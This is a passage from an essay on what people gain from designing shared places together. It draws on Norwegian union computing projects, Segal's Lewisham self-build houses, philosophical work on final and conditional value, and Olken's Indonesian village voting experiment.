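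Over the summer he gradually realised why the plan made him uneasy. It would produce reports, but the knowledge would belong to two researchers rather than to the members. Interviewing the members would not help much either, because they would be giving opinions on systems they had had no chance to learn about. (Arnstein made the same complaint about surveys of poor mothers.) So the researchers went back to the steering committee with a new definition of the project's results. They would be "actions carried out by the trade unions", locally or nationally, as part of the project or because of it, rather than the contents of a final report, as in most projects. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee approved the definition unanimously.

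Each of the four local unions then formed working groups of six to eight people. About thirty members took part at each site, roughly 120 in all. They did much of the writing themselves and presented their reports to the rest of the membership, which decided the important questions in the usual way. One local union drew up a programme for planning its own activities. Another studied its company's production control system closely enough to get several important features changed.

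Under the new definition, a report that eight metalworkers had researched and written themselves would have counted as a result as soon as it was written, however clumsy it was, because writing it was something the union did. Even a brilliant report by the two researchers would not have counted unless a union acted on it. This fits the idea that the process matters to those who take part, but it also makes failure harder to detect, since almost anything a union did in those years might count as a result.

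Nygaard is not a neutral source, and he doesn't report any test of what members learned. But people do seem to have used what the members learned. The national agreement of 1975 let unions elect shop stewards who specialised in computer systems, and Norway had about 2,000 of them by the time Nygaard wrote. Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation and Democracy* (1995) also counts textbooks and vocational training programmes among the results. These could teach metalworkers who had never joined a working group, which makes learning easier to pass on than most of what participants gain.

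The unionists were also particular about what they learned. Nygaard's circle refused to teach members the standard curriculum for programmers and managers because they thought it had management's aims built into it. A course can teach people a great deal and still fail them if it only teaches them to see their work as their employer does. More often, participants miss out on learning because the experts leave with all the useful knowledge, an approach Nygaard himself nearly took.

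### Control over one's circumstances

People control their circumstances to the extent that their decisions affect those circumstances. A tenant whose landlord happens to install the kitchen she would have picked gets what she wants, but she has no control over it. If the landlord lets her choose by ticking a box on a form, she controls which kitchen she gets, but she probably gains nothing else, since she can tick a box without using any skill, learning anything or meeting anyone.

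Walter Segal's houses in Lewisham, in south-east London, offered people much more control than that. Segal, an architect, had devised a simple timber-frame building method that amateurs could manage. According to Build It's *Close to Home*, two groups of residents used it to build 27 houses between 1979 and 1984. Lewisham Council supplied the land, which C20 Society describes as unsuitable for conventional building. The residents also made many of the design decisions, and Ragpicking History compares the method to Meccano, the construction toy, because it left them so many options. Colin Ward, who had introduced Turner's book, quotes one of the builders, Ken Atkins, on the indescribable feeling of finally having control over what he was doing.

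Atkins is one man, and he was talking about a house he had just built and evidently liked. But accounts like his are more informative than those of the Boston self-builders, because the council chose the builders by ballot from its housing waiting lists. In a 1983 talk quoted by openDemocracy, Segal said that the first fourteen families needed no capital and that neither age nor occupation ruled anyone out. Segal gave them some basic training, and tradespeople taught them skills such as plumbing. So these were not people who had always dreamed of building a house and saved up for it. They had still agreed to build when the council offered, though, and people who hated the idea presumably said no.

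Each Lewisham family decided about its own house, but thirty people planning a square have to share control, and each may have very little. If they vote on where to put the gate, one resident's vote will rarely change the result, and a resident who always loses has no more control than a neighbour who stayed at home. A persuasive resident may have more influence by arguing than by voting. The group can still have control that none of its members had before, as the union did at the company that changed its production system. Whether that is good for each member probably depends on how much she sees the group's decisions as her own.

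Someone with authority can take this benefit away by overruling the group or, less visibly, by leaving it only trivial questions to decide. The tenants on the Oregon housing team had some control over floor plans but could not decide whether their homes would remain standing.

### Being someone whose view counts

Recognition here means being treated as someone whose view must be considered and answered. People can have it without controlling the outcome. Suppose a resident writes to object that the new square will flood. The council's engineer visits her, goes through her letter line by line, admits that she is right about the north corner, and shows her why repairing it would cost more than the whole playground. The square stays as it was, but the engineer has treated her as someone whose objection could have changed it.

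People can also have control without recognition. A landowner whose signature the project needs can block anything he likes, even if the other participants think he is a fool and talk to him only because they must.

Nygaard describes a discussion group he formed with some trade unionists in the late 1960s. He was the only researcher. The others worked in chemical plants, transport, hotels and offices, and he writes that their expertise was as important to the work as his. A later episode, which he tells at his own expense, is more convincing than that statement, which is easy for an expert to make. Two Danish colleagues told him that the Danish Trade Union School had asked them to give a week-long course. He enthusiastically began planning it while they said nothing. Eventually they explained that they had decided he should not take part, except perhaps on the last day, because Danish researchers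 should handle cooperation with Danish unions. Nygaard had wanted a movement in which no single person was indispensable, but he admits that experiencing this was less pleasant than talking about it.

The story suggests that an expert may sometimes have to leave the room before the others will treat one another as knowledgeable. Staying and being nice does not always have the same effect. A facilitator who writes every suggestion on a sticky note and calls each one great has not treated any of them as a view that might be right or wrong.

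Participants would also lose this benefit if they found out that the decision had been made before they were asked. They might even lose it retrospectively, because they would see that what had felt like respect was only politeness. The resident who had learned to read a site plan would lose much less from the same discovery, because she would still have that skill.

### Ties with others

Ties are valued relationships that outlast the occasion that produced them. People can form them while doing very little designing. For example, two neighbours who arrive for a planning meeting, find it cancelled, and go for a drink together may become friends, even though they gain nothing else from the process.

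Working together probably helps people form ties. Segal recalled that the Lewisham families helped one another voluntarily, and that the less he tried to control them, the more goodwill he found. Their children played on the site, and the older ones could help if they liked. RIBA Journal traces Church Grove, a later housing scheme in the same borough, to Kareem Dayes, a young musician who could not afford a home. He had grown up on Walters Way, one of Segal's two streets, which his parents had helped build, and he set out to do something similar with his own generation.

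In Frieze's *A Way Out?*, present-day residents say the community is strong and describe it as a legacy of the original ethos. Their accounts are weaker evidence for this legacy than they seem, because only four of the original builders are still there and most of the people praising the community moved into finished houses. The builders may have started neighbourly habits that newcomers picked up. But the houses also stand close together on small wooded plots, which makes it easy to know one's neighbours, and people who buy an unusual timber house in a cul-de-sac may be inclined to like others who have done the same. If the layout explains most of the community's strength, a developer could have produced much the same community by copying the layout, without residents building anything themselves.

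Ties can also be bad. Two neighbours who used to nod to each other may cross the road to avoid each other after their group has argued for a year about a market. Ties also end when people move away, or when the process makes participants compete for the same small budget.

### Attachment to what was made

People are attached to a thing, as the term is used here, when they care about it partly because they helped to make it. For example, a woman who pressed one blue tile into a mosaic on her school wall when she was seven might still go a little out of her way to walk past it when she visits her mother. She might do this even though a teacher drew the design and told her where to put the tile, and she has lost touch with everyone in the class.

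This is close to what Alexander and colleagues meant when they asked whether people psychologically own the places they use, but it does not require the control they thought went with it, since the woman with the tile never had any. Liking a thing isn't enough, though. The newcomers on Segal's streets may love their houses as much as the builders did, but their love can't come from having built them, so we learn little about this good from it.

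Attachment is perhaps the least certain good of the six because it can look like a mistake, but people can care about something without believing anything false about it. Someone who thinks a wobbly table is beautiful because he made it may be biased, and psychologists have run experiments in which people overvalue things they assembled themselves. The woman, however, doesn't think her tile is better than the tiles beside it. She has a connection with the wall that other people lack, which makes her visits to her mother slightly better.

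Demolition would destroy the connection, and so would a renovation that kept the mosaic but replaced the tiles. Committees can also destroy it earlier, during the design process. If a resident's sketch for a bench goes through five rounds of revision and becomes a standard catalogue bench, she may find nothing of hers in it, even though she took part at every stage.

### What participants report

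Researchers in participatory design call these benefits "user gains" but have studied them surprisingly little. *Understanding Co-Design Practice as a Process of "Welldoing"* (Davis, Tuckey and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation: evaluators usually assess whether the product fits its purpose or, as with Arnstein's ladder, how much influence people had over it, so they don't record what participants gained from the process.

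For *User gains and PD aims*, Bossen, Dindler and Iversen interviewed pupils, teachers, administrators and consultants about three years after a project in Danish primary schools had ended. People still reported gains, which were related to the networks in which they acted. Ideas from the project had spread within the schools and through relationships between organisations. The reports are more credible because people's initial enthusiasm had had three years to fade. However, the interviewees were relying on memory and may have been proud of the project, and the study had no comparison group of similar schools without the project.

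Bossen, Dindler and Iversen then studied a less successful project, on technology for museums. For *Impediments to user gains* (2012), they held ten interviews with its participants. Experienced designers had run the project with well-established techniques, yet many of the participants' accounts were of frustration. The researchers identified three obstacles: the parties never resolved their different aims, they had different ideas of what technology was, and nobody had set out clearly how they would work together.

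Ten interviews are too few to show how common such trouble is, but they do show that good techniques don't guarantee gains. The obstacles also seem likely to undermine particular benefits of taking part. Even a capable participant will find it hard to use her abilities if she doesn't know what the others expect of her. If the project has two aims and only one guides the decisions, the people who came for the other will learn that their views count for little.

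Garde and van der Voort report more encouraging results from health care in *Participants' view on personal gains and PD process*. They asked people in a large project what they thought they had gained and how far they had taken part. They conclude that a well-run project can produce most of the benefits that the literature predicts, though they found the benefits to individuals hard to assess. This is not surprising, since a nurse can say whether she enjoyed the meetings but will find it much harder to say whether they made her better at her job than another year on the ward would have.

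Davis and colleagues tried to identify the possible benefits more systematically. They ran two workshops with co-design practitioners, 33 at a design conference in Bilbao and 8 at a university in London. They used a scheme by the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, which lists nine basic human needs, including affection, understanding, participation, creation, identity and freedom, and various ways of satisfying each. The practitioners imagined a co-design process from the point of view of the people it would involve, and marked which ways of satisfying a need they could imagine observing. They marked at least one under almost every need.

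Nobody measured any participant's well-being in these workshops, and Davis and colleagues say they were exploring which needs co-design might satisfy, not which it does. Their findings record what professionals believe their work can do for people. These professionals had chosen to spend an afternoon on the question, so it is unsurprising that they saw benefits. Davis and colleagues also cite research that links art workshops and quilting with better health, which makes it plausible that making cardboard models with neighbours does some good too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a co-designed plan may need a planning committee's approval and a quilt usually doesn't.

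Max-Neef's list of nine needs includes idleness, which covers daydreaming, resting and remembering old times. A design process that takes forty evenings may satisfy several of the other needs while leaving people less time for idleness, and a questionnaire about the benefits of taking part is unlikely to include a question about that lost time.

Bødker and Kyng (2018) argue in *Participatory Design that Matters* that user gains should mean more than a better process for those directly involved, and that solutions controlled by future users are more important. This priority is hard to fault, since a hospital system may have thirty people taking part in its design and ten thousand using it. But it doesn't show that the thirty gained nothing, or that their gains aren't worth knowing about.

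### Designing alone

A person designing alone can have four of the six goods, and may well have more of some of them than a member of a group would. Sam Rodia, an Italian immigrant, built the Watts Towers in Los Angeles by himself. Elster notes that it took him 33 years and that he used debris he had picked up in the city's streets. Rodia exercised his abilities and showed them publicly, and he must have learned a good deal about building with scrap. He alone decided what to build. If he was attached to the result, no colleague's revisions could weaken that attachment.

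A solitary builder can learn from a roof that leaks, but Mill's kind of learning, in which people come to weigh interests other than their own, is much harder to do alone. An architect can imagine what an old man on the far side of the square would say about the steps, and may get it right, but the old man isn't there to correct any mistakes.

Ties and recognition both require other people, but those people don't have to be designing anything. The choir member has friends in the choir, and a chess club may greatly respect her opinion on an opening. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that designing *together* has a special value. Many activities besides design seem to provide the goods that need a group. Control over one's surroundings and attachment to what one has made have more to do with designing, but a person can get both without a group.

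The difficulty is smaller when what is being designed is shared. If Rodia had wanted to build his towers in the neighbourhood's square, his complete control would have left everyone else with none. The residents can all have some control over the square only if they plan it together, and to do that they must each count as someone whose view the others have to answer. Singing in a choir can't give them that standing, because choir members, however much they respect one another, aren't deciding what gets built outside their homes.

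## Whether the process is valuable for its own sake

Much of what people gain from designing together may be valuable only for what it leads to. A resident who has learned to read a site plan can use the skill when the council next wants to move a bus stop, and neighbours who became friends while working on a cardboard model can water each other's plants. Imagining a case in which these benefits make no difference can help show whether the process is also valuable for its own sake.

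### Two towns with the same square

Suppose two towns each have an empty lot of the same size. In one, an architect designs a public square on her own. In the other, thirty residents spend a winter designing a square with an architect's help. By coincidence, the two squares turn out identical in every detail.

The towns would normally still differ in other ways, so we have to even those out. Suppose thirty people in the town that received its square spent as many winter evenings out as the designers, some at a class on drainage and council budgets and the rest in a choir, and that they learned as much and made as many friends. Suppose also that volunteers look after the square that residents designed, and council staff look after the other one equally well. Is anything still better for the residents who did the designing?

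Many people will want to say that the designers are better off. They may be right, but the case is hard to imagine as described. Even when told that the friendships are equal, someone may still picture a friendlier town around the square that residents designed, and so count a benefit that the case rules out. If the singers enjoyed their evenings exactly as much as the designers did, anyone who thinks that only pleasure is ultimately good for people must say that the designers are no better off. Others think that using one's abilities is good for its own sake, but singing uses abilities too, and we can suppose that the choir took on difficult music.

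So the case tests only whether designing one's own square offers anything that a good substitute would not. If we judge the towns equal, designing may still have final value, because singing might have just as much. Some differences between the towns can't be removed without letting the other town design its square too. The thirty designers decided what part of their own town would be like, had to answer one another's objections in doing so, and made something they now walk through every day. Anyone who still prefers the designers' position has to think that at least one of these facts is good for them.

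The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a more drastic test, which asks whether a thing would have value if it existed in complete isolation. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* contrasts this test with looking at how people value the thing. Moore's test is of little use here, because a meeting with no town and nothing to plan would not be a planning meeting. The comparison of the two towns avoids this problem by removing only the rival explanations and keeping the surroundings.

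### Results and how they come about

Economic models usually describe a choice by what the chooser ends up with. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people's preferences can also depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she does not want to rush over and take it herself. She sits in the same chair either way. Sen calls the chair alone the "culmination outcome", and the chair together with how she came to sit in it the "comprehensive outcome".

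The squares can be described in the same way. Let *x* be the bare result, which is the finished square. Let *p1* be the process in which a particular resident helps to design it, and *p0* the process in which an architect designs it without her. If V stands for how good the whole thing is for that resident, then her process value is

V(*x*, *p1*) − V(*x*, *p0*).

This difference still includes later benefits such as skills and friendships. The two-towns case holds those fixed too, so if we call them *b*, it asks about

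V(*x*, *b*, *p1*) − V(*x*, *b*, *p0*).

If this second difference is zero, all of her process value came from what the process led to, or from things she could have had just as well in the choir.

The formula doesn't determine what number to put in. It does show that the number is for one resident, and that her neighbour at the same meetings may have a different one. Sen's example of the guest shows only that someone can reasonably have a preference about how a result comes about, but V is supposed to measure what is good for the resident, and she could be wrong about that.

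In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) illustrates the difference between valuing something and its having value with a tattered teddy bear, which has no value although a child values it for its own sake. A resident might value planning meetings in the same way. This is a reason for caution about enthusiastic reports from self-builders and design teams, which show how people value the process but don't establish that it has value. Still, when adults who know what an activity involves keep valuing it for its own sake, that is some evidence in its favour, and probably better than most of the evidence philosophers have.

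### Valuable for its own sake, on a condition

People who ask whether a process is valuable for its own sake often take the phrase to mean that the process is valuable whatever else is true. The usual vocabulary encourages this reading, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists both "in itself" and "for its own sake" as traditional terms for intrinsic value.

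*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) draws two separate distinctions. The first is between final and instrumental value. The second is between things that are valuable in themselves, unconditionally, and things whose value comes from another source and so depends on a condition. Something can therefore be good as an end but only under a condition. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a person may want a mink coat partly for its own sake, as something lovely to have, although she would hardly want it if coats were of no use to anyone.

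Langton discusses Kant's view of happiness, which has the same structure. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it was good only in someone with a good will, so a swindler's happy retirement would not make the world better. Langton gives three possible explanations for this condition: happiness might help a person act on their good will, they might deserve it, or their good will might make it valuable by choosing it. She thinks Kant mainly meant desert, while Korsgaard emphasises choice. So something's value can depend on a condition other than its usefulness. For instance, designing a square might be good for people only if they chose to take part.

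Korsgaard also thinks that philosophers who conflate the two distinctions wrongly infer that if something is good only because people enjoy it, it must be a mere means to enjoyment. A resident who enjoys arguing about where the market stalls should go wants to have that argument, and might not accept an equally pleasant evening of bingo instead. The argument may be good for her only if she enjoys it, even if enjoyment isn't all she wants. This weakens the step in the two-towns case that matched the pleasures of the choir and the meetings, because equally pleasant activities need not be equally valuable.

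Other philosophers have used this kind of distinction for things whose history matters. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss the claim that some things have final value that does not come from their internal properties. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A copy with the same stitching would lack what makes people want the original. Shelly Kagan uses the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, and he suggests in his abstract on PhilArchive that a thing's intrinsic value may sometimes depend on its being useful.

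Langton would describe some of these cases differently. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. Whichever description is right, if two identical dresses can differ in value because of who wore them, the identical squares in the two towns could differ in value because of who designed them. But a critic could reply that the more expensive dress is only a celebrity's old dress, and that people who pay extra for it are making the child's mistake about the teddy bear.

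### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why the condition matters. Suppose a square designed by an expert is worth 12 to a resident, one she helped to design is worth 10, and taking part is worth 3 to her. These figures leave out the later benefits and the evenings she gives up.

If taking part always adds its 3, the shared design is worth 10 + 3 = 13 to her, so she is better off with the slightly worse square than with the expert's, which is worth 12. The shared process is better for her whenever taking part is worth more than the loss in quality, which here is 2. If the expert's plan were worth 14, it would again be better for her.

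Now suppose that taking part adds its 3 only if the residents' choices shaped the result. The shared design still comes to 13, because their choices did shape it. The total changes when residents go through the meetings without affecting what gets built. For example, the council might build the expert's plan whatever they decide, or it might have already settled on a weaker plan worth 10.

| What happens | Worth of the square | Total if taking part always counts | Total if it counts only when choices shaped the result |
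|---|---|---|---|
| An expert designs the square alone | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Residents design the square | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Residents meet, but the council builds the expert's plan regardless | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Residents meet, but the council builds a weaker plan it had already chosen | 10 | 13 | 10 |

If taking part always counts, the best option is to hold the meetings and ignore them, because the residents then get the expert's square plus the 3 for taking part. The weaker plan with pointless meetings also scores higher than the expert working alone, by 13 to 12. If taking part counts only when it shapes the result, the shared design is best, the ignored meetings add nothing to the value of the expert's plan, and the weaker plan comes last.

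The unconditional view thus implies that a council that cares about its residents should stage a consultation and throw away the results. Even setting aside any harm done by the deception, it seems odd to say that the residents had the full value of designing their square when they did not design it. They may have gained something else, such as an interesting way to spend the winter, but the value of designing the square itself is most plausibly conditional.

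The condition needs careful wording. In the town with the shared design, the residents' choices made a difference in the relevant sense, even though an architect would have drawn exactly the same square without them. If they had put the market on the north side, it would be there now. A harder case is a council that secretly planned to overrule the residents if they departed from its favourite layout, but never had to because they happened to choose it. The residents used their judgement, and the layout came from them, but they did not control the result, since the council would have rejected any other layout. Someone who mainly values the use of abilities will probably let the 3 stand, but someone who values control will not.

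Residents can also have partial influence over a design. If they settle a share *s* of it and the value of taking part shrinks in proportion, that value is 3*s*. If the shared plan is worth 10 whatever the share, the total is 10 + 3*s*, which exceeds the expert plan's 12 only if residents settle more than two-thirds of the design. But if the expert makes good decisions about the remainder, the loss in quality should shrink as well, from 2 to 2*s*. The total is then 12 − 2*s* + 3*s*, or 12 + *s*, so even a small real share helps. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the place. An expert can choose the drainage while residents choose the seating, but a staircase can't be divided this way because a mistake in one half spoils the whole.

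If the value of the process is always added, V(*x*, *p*) is the sum of two independent parts, one for the square and one for the process. The conditional view gives up that independence, because whether the meetings count depends on how they are connected to the square. Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, discusses such "separability" conditions and doesn't assume that they hold. He also describes a way of valuing processes that he calls dependent and non-instrumental. A process may need to serve its purpose to have this value, but the value comes from something else, such as what the process symbolises or is evidence of. Residents might value a council's habit of building what they design as a sign that it takes them seriously, though the sign would mean little if the council ignored the designs.

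### Anderson and Arneson on procedures

Political philosophers have debated a larger version of this question, whether democracy is worth having apart from its results. Elizabeth Anderson, who works in Dewey's tradition, holds that it is, but that this further value depends on democracy being useful. According to Knowt's study notes on her 2009 chapter in *Contemporary Debates in Political Philosophy*, she compares democracy to shopping. People shop to get things, but many also enjoy the shopping. Voting and public discussion can likewise be worth something beyond the policies they produce, but they would lose much of that value if the government never did what citizens wanted. The notes also cite Singapore, whose government claims to satisfy its citizens. Anderson replies that people would prefer to govern themselves even if a dictatorship promised to give them what they want.

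The comparison with Singapore is weaker than it looks. People may prefer democracy because they don't believe dictators' promises, which is a concern about results. Shopping is a better example, though it leaves unclear when the condition applies. People often enjoy an afternoon in the shops and come home with nothing, but they would not enjoy a street of shops that never had anything worth buying. Shopping has to be useful in general, but not on every trip.

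If the same holds for design, a group whose square is never built for lack of money could still have done something worth doing, as the UTOPIA researchers and graphic workers may have done even though their page-layout system never went into regular use. On a stricter version, taking part counts only if this particular square turns out well. Suppose the residents design a square that floods and is worth only 2 to each of them, while an expert's mediocre plan would have been worth 4. If the 3 for taking part is always added, the flooded square comes out ahead, 5 to 4. On the strict version it loses, 2 to 4, which seems the better result, since residents with a flooded square would not want to hear that the process was worth it. Yet the strict version seems too harsh on people who designed well and had bad luck.

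Richard Arneson rejects the idea that a procedure can be just apart from what it produces. According to a reader's notes on his essay *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, published on adambrown.info, Arneson thinks people should choose between democracy and autocracy by which has the better results. He accepts evidence that democracy usually does best, but thinks it could have turned out otherwise. The philosopher Jason Brennan takes the same view, comparing democracy to a hammer that people are obliged to replace if they find a better one.

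Arneson's opponents argue that people will always disagree about which results are just, but can still recognise a fair way of settling the disagreement. Residents who can't agree about a market might all accept a vote. This may be a good defence of voting, but it gives little support to designing together. If an architect draws one plan with a market and one without, tossing a coin between them is fair to everyone, even though no resident has designed anything. David Estlund has used the coin toss against the claim that democracy is valuable simply because it is fair.

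Arneson and Anderson may disagree less about the two towns than one would expect. Arneson's claim is about what justifies giving people power over others. What happens to the residents during the winter is a result of choosing one procedure over another, so he can count it. He has elsewhere defended the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and nothing in his account of justice rules out that a share in designing one's town is one of them. He would add Anderson's 3 to the other results and choose the procedure with the larger total. If that procedure were not the one that let the residents decide, he would deny that they were entitled to decide. So one can accept that procedures are justified only by results and still think that the residents who designed their square are better off, provided that "results" means Sen's comprehensive outcomes.

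Ziliotti (2020), in *Democracy's Value*, describes contributory value, a further possibility that fits Anderson's view of democracy as a way of life. Something has contributory value when it is part of a valuable whole, as one person's marching was part of the 1963 March on Washington. The march would have gone ahead without her, so she was not necessary to it in the way that Martin Luther King was, but her marching still had value as part of it. A resident's design work might similarly have value as part of a town's running its own affairs. This explains how a small contribution could matter even when one person's vote rarely changes anything. However, the resident's contribution can have this value without making the resident any better off.

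### Games and difficult achievements

Games are the clearest examples of people caring how a result comes about. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, and the easiest way to get it there is to walk over and drop it in. The rules forbid this, and she accepts the rules because without them she would not be playing golf.

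Suits also imagined a Utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could need, but some inhabitants still want to build houses by hand. Since anyone can have a perfect house at once, their building is a game, and finishing the house is like getting the ball in the hole in golf. Residents who could have an excellent square from an architect but decide to design one themselves are in a similar position. At the end of Suits's story, the inhabitants can't bear the thought that they are only playing, and they begin to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones. Some of the praise for buildings designed by their users may have a similar origin.

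C. Thi Nguyen develops the idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes people who play because they value winning from people who take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which he calls striving play. Striving players must really try to win while the game lasts, though winning has no lasting importance to them. In Twister, for example, the funniest part is when everyone falls over, but it isn't funny if somebody falls on purpose. On this account, people can pursue a goal seriously even when their main reason for pursuing it is the activity itself. So the residents may care about more than paving, even though they argued about it at length.

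In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford explains why the struggle might be worth having. On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person brings about competently and not just by luck. A process is difficult because of the effort it takes. She argues that difficult achievements are valuable largely because they exercise our will and our reason, which belong to human nature, and so they can be valuable even when the product is worth nothing. A climber who reaches a summit by a hard route has achieved something even if most people at the top came by cable car.

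On Bradford's view, the residents may achieve more than an architect who has designed thirty squares, even if they produce the same plan, because the work is harder for them. Residents who only approve the architect's proposals don't count as achieving the design, and neither does a group that picks a good layout by accident, since it hasn't brought the layout about competently. In the town that received its square, the achievement belongs to the architect. Designing together moves it from her to thirty residents, who must divide the credit, and she may have several other squares to design that year while they have only this one. The difference is real for the residents, but someone adding up the achievements in both towns might find it rather small.

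### Living with the result

Designing a square differs from playing a game because other people have to live with the outcome. Nobody needs the golf ball to be in the hole, so a golfer who takes nine strokes instead of four harms no one, and enjoying the challenge is a complete defence of the inefficiency. But a neighbour who never came to a meeting still needs the square. In the worked example, she gets a place worth 10 when she could have had one worth 12, and she gets nothing in return, so she could fairly ask for a better justification than the participants' enjoyment.

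The goal of a design process also matters after the activity ends. Players can stop caring about winning when they put the board away, but a father with a pushchair will still have to deal with the steps that the residents chose. Obstacles that would improve a game can also spoil a design process. If a facilitator hid the drainage survey to make the puzzle more interesting, the residents would have a harder task and, if they solved it, perhaps a greater achievement on Bradford's account, but she would deserve to lose her job. Unlike golfers, who accept rules that make it harder to get the ball into the hole, the residents should look for the easiest way to a good square and welcome difficulty only when it comes from the problem.

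The same dependence on the outcome gives people who take part in design a control and standing that a game or a choir can't provide. Architecture students who draw imaginary squares for examinations have neither, although some of those squares are harder to design than anything in the two towns. The students don't decide how anyone will live, and nobody has to answer their objections as a neighbour. Control and standing are the best reason to think that the residents who designed their square are better off. But because both disappear when the choices have no effect, they support the view that the process has conditional value more than the view that its value is unconditional.

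Cooking dinner for friends is a closer comparison than golf. A host may choose a more ambitious dish than she needs to because she likes cooking, and her guests will happily eat food a little worse than a restaurant's. But they wouldn't forgive her for undercooked chicken, however much she enjoyed preparing it, and she should ask about allergies before she starts. Residents also have less choice than dinner guests, who can decline the invitation, because most people who live around a square can't opt out of the result.

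## Experiments that separate the process from the result

People's judgements about two imaginary towns probably depend a good deal on who tells the story. Economists and psychologists have made similar comparisons with real people, giving some a say and others less or none while trying to keep the outcome the same. Most of the decisions in these experiments were small, and none involved designing a town square. But the experiments give some idea of how much people care about having a say when it makes little difference to what they get.

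### A direct vote in Indonesian villages

The best field evidence comes from *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010), which reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. All were in a government programme, funded by a World Bank loan, that paid for small works such as roads and irrigation. Each village proposed two projects, a general one and one that only women chose. Representatives normally settled both at village meetings. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, but only about 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or delegates.

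Olken randomly assigned 17 of the villages to choose by direct vote instead, while 32 kept their meetings. Each ballot had a picture and a description of every project, and nearly every hamlet had its own polling station. An average of 807 people voted, about 79 per cent of those eligible and roughly twenty times as many as came to the meetings. Both groups of villages drew up their lists of options in the same way, with each hamlet nominating one general project and one women's project. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing from a list, and the voters did no more designing than people in the villages that kept their meetings.

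For the general project, the vote hardly changed the type of work that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of the projects in the voting villages and 61 per cent in the others. Yet across both projects, the share of people who said the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the voting villages, the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and satisfaction with the whole programme was 13 points higher. People were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute something to the building work, usually their labour. Most of the effects were larger for the general project alone. Opinions of the president and the village head did not change detectably, which suggests that voting had not simply made people feel better about government.

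Only women could vote on the women's project, and their satisfaction with it rose while men's did not. If the vote had only picked better projects, men should have become more satisfied too, since they would use the same roads and water. But the women's increases were modest, and some of them could be due to chance.

The villages' results differed slightly in where the projects were located. Under voting, the general projects tended to go to hamlets that were more central and had fewer people. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed would rather have had a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite one elsewhere in the village. He therefore recalculated the effects, allowing for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, and whether it was the one the respondent preferred. In the figures below, answers are on a scale from 0 to 100 and both projects are combined.

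| Olken's question | Rise with a direct vote | Rise after allowing for the project chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Did the choice match your wishes? | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Will the project benefit you personally? | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Will you use it? | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Was the choice fair? | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 10.3 | 8.7 |

Most of each effect remains, and Olken concludes that taking part was the main cause, which seems the most likely explanation. But about a third of the rise in expected benefit disappears, so the projects themselves may account for some of the villagers' satisfaction. Five people per village answered the survey, and their answers can't rule out finer differences between roads.

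The voters may also have expected something in return. One village head had planned to steer that year's project to one part of the village, Hamlet Five. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded the people of Hamlet Four to support Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. If such deals were common, some voters were pleased about a future road rather than about having voted. People in the voting villages were 34 points more likely to report that someone had tried to win their support, although only two respondents said that anyone had offered them anything. Olken told MIT News that the people at the meetings knew outsiders were watching and may have chosen more generously than usual. That could be why the two methods led to such similar projects.

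Voting gave villagers little time to exercise their abilities or make friends. Olken estimates that it took ten minutes, compared with three hours for a meeting, and villagers with a vote discussed local development no more than the others did. They had a very small share of control, and perhaps they felt that their view counted. They were also about 19 points more likely to name the type and place of the general project correctly. This might explain part of the result, since it is hard to look forward to using a road if you don't know where it will be.

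Some of their answers are difficult to interpret as process value. Voting for a road doesn't make it more useful to a villager, so if she expects more benefit from it because she voted, she may be overrating it. Satisfaction with the programme is a better measure, but villagers reported it before any project had been funded or built, and only 12 of the 49 general projects later received money. Olken warns that the satisfaction might fade if the choices stayed the same.

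The effect also varied with income. Voting raised the perceived fairness of the choice by about 12 points in a village near the bottom of the sample's income range, but had no effect in one near the top. This would fit the idea that people with few other chances to make decisions gain most from taking part, but that explanation is only a guess, because Olken found no clear pattern by education or past turnout.

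Donald Green, a political scientist then at Yale, told MIT News that both supporters and critics of direct democracy could use the finding. Voting made people see the decisions as more legitimate but did not change who got what.

### Swiss referendums

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer had already looked for something similar in Switzerland. Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. Foreign residents live under the same cantonal laws but can't vote. If referendums made people happier only by producing better policies, foreigners should have gained as much as citizens. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents, Frey and Stutzer found that citizens gained more from living in a canton with easy referendums than foreigners did. They attributed the difference to procedural utility, the satisfaction people get from how a decision comes about.

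Comparing citizens with foreigners doesn't hold the result fixed. As Olken points out, cantons with more direct democracy also have different policies. Citizens could vote for policies that suit citizens, such as spending on things that long-settled families use, and be happier because of those policies. Cantons' constitutions also weren't assigned at random. Places where people trust one another may hold more referendums and also be more pleasant to live in, especially for those who grew up there.

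In 2008 David Dorn and colleagues looked at the question again with newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction. The Indonesian experiment is much stronger evidence because the villages that voted were chosen at random. But it measured satisfaction with one programme, while Frey and Stutzer were trying to explain life satisfaction.

### What people pay to keep a decision

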